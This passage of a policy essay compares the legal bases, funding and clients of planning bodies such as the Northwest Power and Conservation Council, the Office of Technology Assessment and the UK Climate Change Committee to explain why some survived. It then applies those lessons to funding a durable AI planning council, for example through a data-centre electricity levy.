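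Some of those agencies saw the Board as a rival. The Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and levees, was reportedly lobbying against it. In a January 1940 memo published by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Roosevelt told his secretary of war that several people in Congress blamed the Corps for the opposition to the Board's funding. He wanted the chief of engineers to state in writing that the Corps had no objection to the Board.

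The Board had meanwhile moved from public works into social policy. On 10 March 1943 Roosevelt sent Congress the National Resources Planning Board's *National Resources Development Report for 1943* (1943) and its proposals on social security and unemployment relief. Fifteen weeks later Congress abolished the Board in an appropriations act. The Social Security Administration's *Report of the National Resources Planning Board* attributes the decision to a dispute with Roosevelt over domestic policy. The timing fits that explanation, but the engineers' campaign shows that the Board was already in trouble three years earlier. According to PocketLaw's *Sections 48c to 48g omitted*, a copy of notes to the US Code, Congress also forbade the transfer of the Board's functions to any other agency. That October Roosevelt nevertheless assigned long-range planning of public works to his budget office,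 which had shared the task with the Board.

In 1965 Congress created another planning body, the Water Resources Council, to plan only for water. Its roughly 50 professional staff produced two national assessments and dozens of river basin studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Thirty-Five Years of Water Policy*. In 1978 President Carter wanted to cancel about 20 large water projects, and he had the Council's staff check the builders' justifications. Congress kept many of the projects and banned the staff's checks.

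The Council effectively ended under its next chairman, James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, who asked Congress in early 1981 to cut its funding. The 1965 Act let the Council close the river basin commissions without the agreement of the states that sat on them. The National Archives' *Executive Order 12319* (1981) records the closure of all six that year. The Council issued a last set of planning rules in 1983 and has had no money since. The Act is still in force, but the latest funding it authorises for the Council and the commissions is about $8.7 million for the 1979 fiscal year.

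One of the six, the Pacific Northwest River Basins Commission, closed on 30 September 1981, the year the Northwest Council began work. Both bodies had the same four member states, planned for the same river, and faced a president who wanted the federal government to do less planning. A federal council could close the Commission but had no power over the Northwest Council. This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, though the two also differed in their funding and in whether an agency was bound to their plans.

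A temporary commission would avoid the problem of survival, but its recommendations may not be acted on. The seven-member National Water Commission made 232 recommendations in 1973 and disbanded. Its report needed comments from the Water Resources Council before the President could send it to Congress. Five years later, the commission's former executive director said the report was still in "limbo". The Congressional Research Service could trace few later reforms directly to the report, although policy did move towards some of its recommendations.

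The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress but did not plan, and its board was split equally between Republicans and Democrats. In 1995 it had a budget of $22 million and about 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet*. Republicans had just won both houses after promising to shrink the government, and cutting Congress's own staff was an easy way to show they meant it. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Senate Republican committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could "probably" take over many of the office's duties. Other critics said its reports took too long to keep up with legislation, or that it served only a small group in Congress.

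The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995, but Congress never repealed its law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the House voted in 2019 to revive it with $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. GAO, the congressional auditor, was slow to replace it, publishing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The closed office had published about 750 documents in just over two decades, but that figure includes background papers and workshop records, so the gap is smaller than it looks. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

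The UK's National Infrastructure Commission was never established by statute, so ending it would not require repealing a law. In May 2016 ministers promised a law that would have required each Parliament's government to send the Commission a remit letter, according to KHL's *Dismay as UK infrastructure bill dropped* (2016). That October the Treasury minister said the Commission could meet the same objectives without legislation (Kirby (2016), in *National Infrastructure Commission*). It became an executive agency of the Treasury, the department that its recommendations would cost the most. Public Finance's *Infrastructure commission set to become executive agency* (2016) reported that under its charter the government would normally reply to recommendations within six months and give its reasons.

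The Commission assessed the country's infrastructure needs 30 years ahead. Its outspoken chair, Lord Adonis, resigned over Brexit. Davies, of the Institute for Government, a research organisation, then argued that the Commission needed a statute to protect its independence, but it did not get one. In April 2025 the government merged the Commission with the office that oversees major projects and made its commissioners an advisory council. The new body is a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office and reports to ministers in both (UK government (2025)).

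Ministers argued that one organisation should handle both strategy and delivery. The UK government's announcement of the merger, *Government ushers in new era for UK infrastructure delivery*, cited the Commission's own finding that the lack of a long-term plan had raised costs. The Construction Index, a trade publication, thought the Commission had already failed because governments ignored its advice so easily, and gave the cancelled northern legs of the HS2 railway as an example. The merger was a milder end than the others because some of the Commission's work continues, but ministers could carry it out without a vote in Parliament.

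### How the Northwest Council outlived its own doubts

Bonneville pays the Northwest Council's costs out of its power sales revenue. The 1980 Act limits this funding to 0.02 mill (a mill is a tenth of a cent) for each kilowatt-hour of firm power that Bonneville expects to sell that year. Firm power is power that Bonneville guarantees to deliver. If the Council shows that this is too little, Bonneville may raise the limit to as much as 0.10 mill. For every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the Council can receive up to $200,000 at the lower rate and $1 million at the higher one. A household that buys 12,000 kilowatt-hours of Bonneville's power a year contributes at most $1.20.

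The Council's budget goes to Congress as part of Bonneville's, and federal auditors can inspect it, but the Council does not need a new appropriation every year. The formula that limits the budget is flawed because Congress fixed its rates in 1980, and consumer prices have nearly quadrupled since. The limit also falls when Bonneville sells less power, so every conservation target the Council sets slightly reduces what it can spend.

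This arrangement mattered most in the 1990s, when the Northwest Power and Conservation Council doubted whether the region still needed its power plan. Electricity markets were opening to competition, and the Council expected unregulated companies to build most new plants. Bonneville had a surplus and might buy nothing for years. In the draft of its fourth plan, the Council wrote that its advice on Bonneville's purchases was "essentially moot for the time being." It also described planning and regulation as at best approximations of a well-functioning market. The Council conceded that it would be "disingenuous" to suggest that the region's power system could not function without it.

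The Council published an unusually frank case for its own abolition, then listed work that a market might not do. The Council could publish its forecasts, which consultants would keep private. Competitors would concentrate on the next few years, and somebody would still have to work out how running the dams to help fish affected the power supply. The Council pointed out that commodities such as shoes and corn flakes need no independent analysis, but that much of the Northwest's electricity comes from a public river. It also said that many interested parties had asked it to keep taking the long view.

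The Council lasted partly because it would continue unless someone acted to end it. Its money came from the formula whether or not Bonneville was buying power, so a critic would have needed to persuade Congress to change the Act or several states to withdraw. The governors had little reason to help, since the Council gave them a say over fish and a formal say over a federal agency, at almost no cost to their own budgets. In the 1990s the federal government began listing Columbia River salmon as endangered, and the fish programme became more important just as the power plan seemed to lose its purpose.

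Luck also helped the Council survive. The electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 discredited the idea that markets would make planning unnecessary, and utilities returned to the Council's methods. If the crisis had come ten years later, or not at all, the Council might have shrunk to an agency that dealt mainly with fish and kept a small forecasting office.

Congress had also prepared for an attempt to close the Council. If a court strikes down the present Council and the Secretary of Energy has to re-create it as a federal agency, three of the four governors can later have it terminated. Bonneville could then buy no major power plant until Congress passed a law authorising the spending, so closing the Council to free Bonneville from its reviews would leave Bonneville under stricter control. The clause does not cover the present Council, but an AI law could apply the same idea from the start.

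### Planners that somebody needs

MPOs have survived since the 1960s and 1970s because local officials would lose federal road and transit money without them. Congress also sets aside part of the highway programme for their work, recently about $450 million a year. The Reagan administration cut or ended most federal support for regional planning, but support for transport planning survived. The MPOs' members also defend them. In December 2016 federal officials issued a rule that would have made many neighbouring MPOs merge or write joint plans. Local governments objected, and within five months Congress repealed the rule almost unanimously.

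The Dutch Delta Programme has its own fund, which pays out well over €1 billion a year and sets budgets more than a decade ahead. Dike work has continued since 2011 under several cabinets, some of which fell early. A cabinet can still move money between budgets, so the fund does not guarantee anything by itself. The water boards probably matter as much, because they raise their own taxes, pay half the cost of strengthening the main dikes, and would protest if the state stopped paying the other half.

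Texas has no such fund for planning. The legislature pays for the regional groups out of its ordinary budget and could stop. Instead, it has attached more and more money to the plans, so cities that want cheap loans need the state plan to exist. The legislature created the groups after a drought in 1996 and the loan fund after a worse one in 2011. In November 2025 voters agreed to dedicate up to $1 billion a year in sales tax to water for 20 years, starting in 2027.

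### A survivor under threat

The UK's Climate Change Committee has advised governments since 2008, with support from all the main parties for most of that time. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which created the committee. Ward (2025) notes in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* that the pledge depends on her party winning a majority at the next general election. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*, the Conservatives had backed the Act since its inception, and scientists, business leaders and senior Conservatives criticised the plan to drop it. The Conservative Party's *Climate Change Act special Brief* (2025) promises an energy strategy that puts cheap energy first, but a strategy would not bind ministers as the Act does.

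The threat has grown since. Reform UK, which also opposes the net-zero target, has become a major force in British politics, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026). On 2 September 2026 the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie brought a Commons motion to repeal the Act (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Such motions give a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a bill and very rarely lead to a law, so this one mainly kept the pledge in the news.

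The Climate Change Committee's strength helped make it a target. Courts have twice found the government's climate plans unlawful under the Climate Change Act, so a government that wants to abandon the targets has to repeal the Act. A party that wants to remove the committee has had to campaign on doing so, which gives the committee's supporters years to respond. Ministers, by contrast, could ignore the National Infrastructure Commission for eight years and then quickly merge it into another body.

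### Testing the explanations

| Body | Legal basis | Funding | Who used its plans or advice | Political sponsor | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Resources Planning Board | Presidential orders, then a 1939 reorganisation plan | Yearly appropriations | The President; states and cities | Roosevelt | Congress abolished it in 1943 |
| US Water Resources Council | 1965 Act, still in force | Yearly appropriations | Federal water agencies, often unwillingly | Presidents before Reagan | No money since fiscal 1983 |
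| Office of Technology Assessment | 1972 Act, still in force | Yearly appropriations | Congressional committees | Leaders of both parties, until 1995 | Congress ended its funding in 1995 |
| UK National Infrastructure Commission | None; a charter | Treasury budget | Ministers, who could ignore it | The Treasury | Merged in 2025 |
| Northwest Council | 1980 Act and four state laws | Bonneville's power sales | Bonneville, utilities, state regulators | Four governors | Active |
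| MPOs | Federal transport law | Share of highway money, plus local funds | Anyone seeking federal transport money | Local officials, Congress | Active |
| Dutch Delta Programme | 2011 Act | Delta Fund, water board taxes | Water boards, national engineers | Successive cabinets | Active |
| Texas regional water planning groups | 1997 Act | State budget | Cities and water suppliers seeking loans | State legislature | Active |
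| UK Climate Change Committee | 2008 Act | Ministers' budgets | Ministers, Parliament, courts | All main parties, until 2025 | Active; Conservatives pledge repeal |

A statute is the weakest protection in the table. Congress left the laws of 1965 and 1972 in force but stopped funding the bodies they created. The same thing had happened to a law Congress passed in 1931 on planning public works to steady employment. The office responsible for it closed in 1935 for lack of funds, according to the National Archives' *Records of the National Resources Planning Board*. In the United States, a surviving statute mainly makes it easier to revive a defunct body, as the House tried to do in 2019. A statute protects more in Britain, where repeal takes a public fight in Parliament, although ministers there could also weaken the Climate Change Committee by cutting its budget.

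Bodies with dedicated funding have survived better. All three American bodies that did not survive depended on yearly appropriations, while the Northwest Council, the MPOs and the Delta Programme all have dedicated funds. But Texas water planning has lasted since 1997 without a dedicated fund, and so has the Climate Change Committee since 2008. Dedicated funding can also fail if the person entitled to request it chooses not to. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the central bank, so Congress does not have to vote on it each year. In February 2025 its acting director, chosen by President Trump, told the central bank that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter. Watt, as chairman of the Water Resources Council, had done much the same. At the Northwest Council, eight members chosen by four governors decide how much to request, and Bonneville must pay it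 up to a limit.

Whether a body had a client that needed its plan explains more of the cases, as long as "need" means that the client would lose something specific without it. Congressional committees valued the Office of Technology Assessment's reports, but none of them lost money or authority when it closed. Without a state water plan, a Texas city would lose access to cheap loans. The Water Resources Council's supposed clients were federal dam builders, who were better off without it. The Northwest Council is a harder case, because Bonneville did not need a power plan in the 1990s. But Bonneville did need a fish programme, because the law required it to protect fish, and the Council wrote both.

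Bipartisan appointment did not save the Office of Technology Assessment, and support from both parties was not enough for the Climate Change Committee once one of them changed its mind. Splitting the power of appointment between several governments seems to work better than splitting the seats between parties. The Water Resources Council consisted of cabinet members and other federal officials, so a new president could replace nearly all of them within weeks. No single election can do that to the Northwest Council, because several governments appoint its members.

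Some of the closures also followed fights that the planners could not win. Carter used the Water Resources Council in his campaign against dams, and the National Resources Planning Board took up social security while the engineers were lobbying against the Board. Planners cannot avoid every fight. The Northwest Council has fought homebuilders, utilities and fish advocates, and it survived because these opponents did not vote on its budget.

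Nine cases are not enough to separate these explanations with any confidence. Most survivors have several advantages at once, and the list leaves out minor planning bodies that closed without anyone writing about them. The safest reading is that dedicated funds keep a body going through years when nobody needs its plan, and that a client with something to lose defends those funds.

### What has happened to AI bodies

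Governments have been reorganising their AI bodies much faster than their water and transport planners. Britain set up its AI Council, a committee of outside experts, in 2019 and closed it in 2023. It set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018. Ministers intended to give the Centre a statute, as they had intended for the National Infrastructure Commission, but never did. They closed its advisory board in 2023 and renamed the rest in 2024, keeping it as a unit of the science ministry.

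The two governments' testing offices have done better. Britain's began as a taskforce in 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work. The American office grew out of President Biden's 2023 order on AI and outlasted it. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and American companies' competitiveness.

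Neither office has a statute of its own, independent money or members chosen by more than one government. Ministers had wanted a law to make the British institute independent, but postponed it. Both offices still outlived a change of ruling party, though they are only a few years old, so this is weak evidence. Both had skills that a government of either party could use, such as testing a model's ability to write malware, which few other officials can do. They also survived partly by changing what they studied. A renamed office keeps its staff and computers, but it can stop studying a risk without announcing it, and the public may then lose sight of that risk.

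A statute has not been enough to keep AI planning going in the United States. The 2020 law that requires a national AI research plan is still in force, but the update due in May 2026 seems not to have appeared. The 1965 water law also remains in force, and in both cases nobody outside the administration loses anything specific when officials neglect their duty.

Money for AI has been just as unsteady. In August 2024, weeks after taking office, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced without setting aside the money, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. The following June, Labour promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in the same city. The researchers who had expected the first machine lost most of a year, in a field where chips become outdated within a few years. A dedicated fund like the Dutch one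 would have prevented this, because the Conservatives could not have announced more spending than the fund held.

### Paying for an AI council

The Northwest formula would transfer fairly easily to an AI resource planner. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) proposes a national fund for the electricity grid, modelled on the highway fund and paid for partly by an excise tax on data centres. The fund would be far larger than a planning body needs, since it would also cover construction, training and help with household bills, but a tiny share of the revenue from such a tax could support a council.

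A charge on US data centres' electricity at the Northwest Council's upper rate of 0.10 mill per kilowatt-hour would have raised $17.6 million in 2023, when they used 176 billion kilowatt-hours. It would raise between $32.5 million and $58 million at the usage the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory projects for 2028. The Office of Technology Assessment's last full budget was $37 million in 2019 dollars, so these sums are about right for a body of analysts. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $88,000, too little to influence where anyone builds.

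Such a levy would give the council a stake in the growth of data centres, because its budget would rise with their consumption. Congress could avoid that by setting a budget that rises only with inflation and adjusting the levy's rate each year to collect that amount. It would also have to make the appropriation permanent. Otherwise the money would go into the Treasury, and a later Congress could close the council by not funding it, as Congress did with the Water Resources Council.

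The council would still need clients. Congress could create them for a resource plan by making federal grants for power lines depend on the plan, which would give governors and utilities a reason to defend the council. An AI risk plan has fewer natural defenders. Hospitals and utilities might value early warnings about hacking tools, but the companies with the most at stake would often prefer that nobody set a threshold. If one council wrote both plans, as the Northwest Council does for power and fish, the resource plan's clients would also be protecting the risk plan, and each plan could help the other survive a period when it seemed unnecessary.

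The same arrangement would give the council two sets of opponents. The National Resources Planning Board might have lasted longer if it had kept to public works. But the Board largely chose to move into social policy, while the 1980 Act required the Northwest Council to take on both power and fish. An AI council would be more likely to survive if Congress assigned it the risk plan at the start than if its members added one after a frightening test result.
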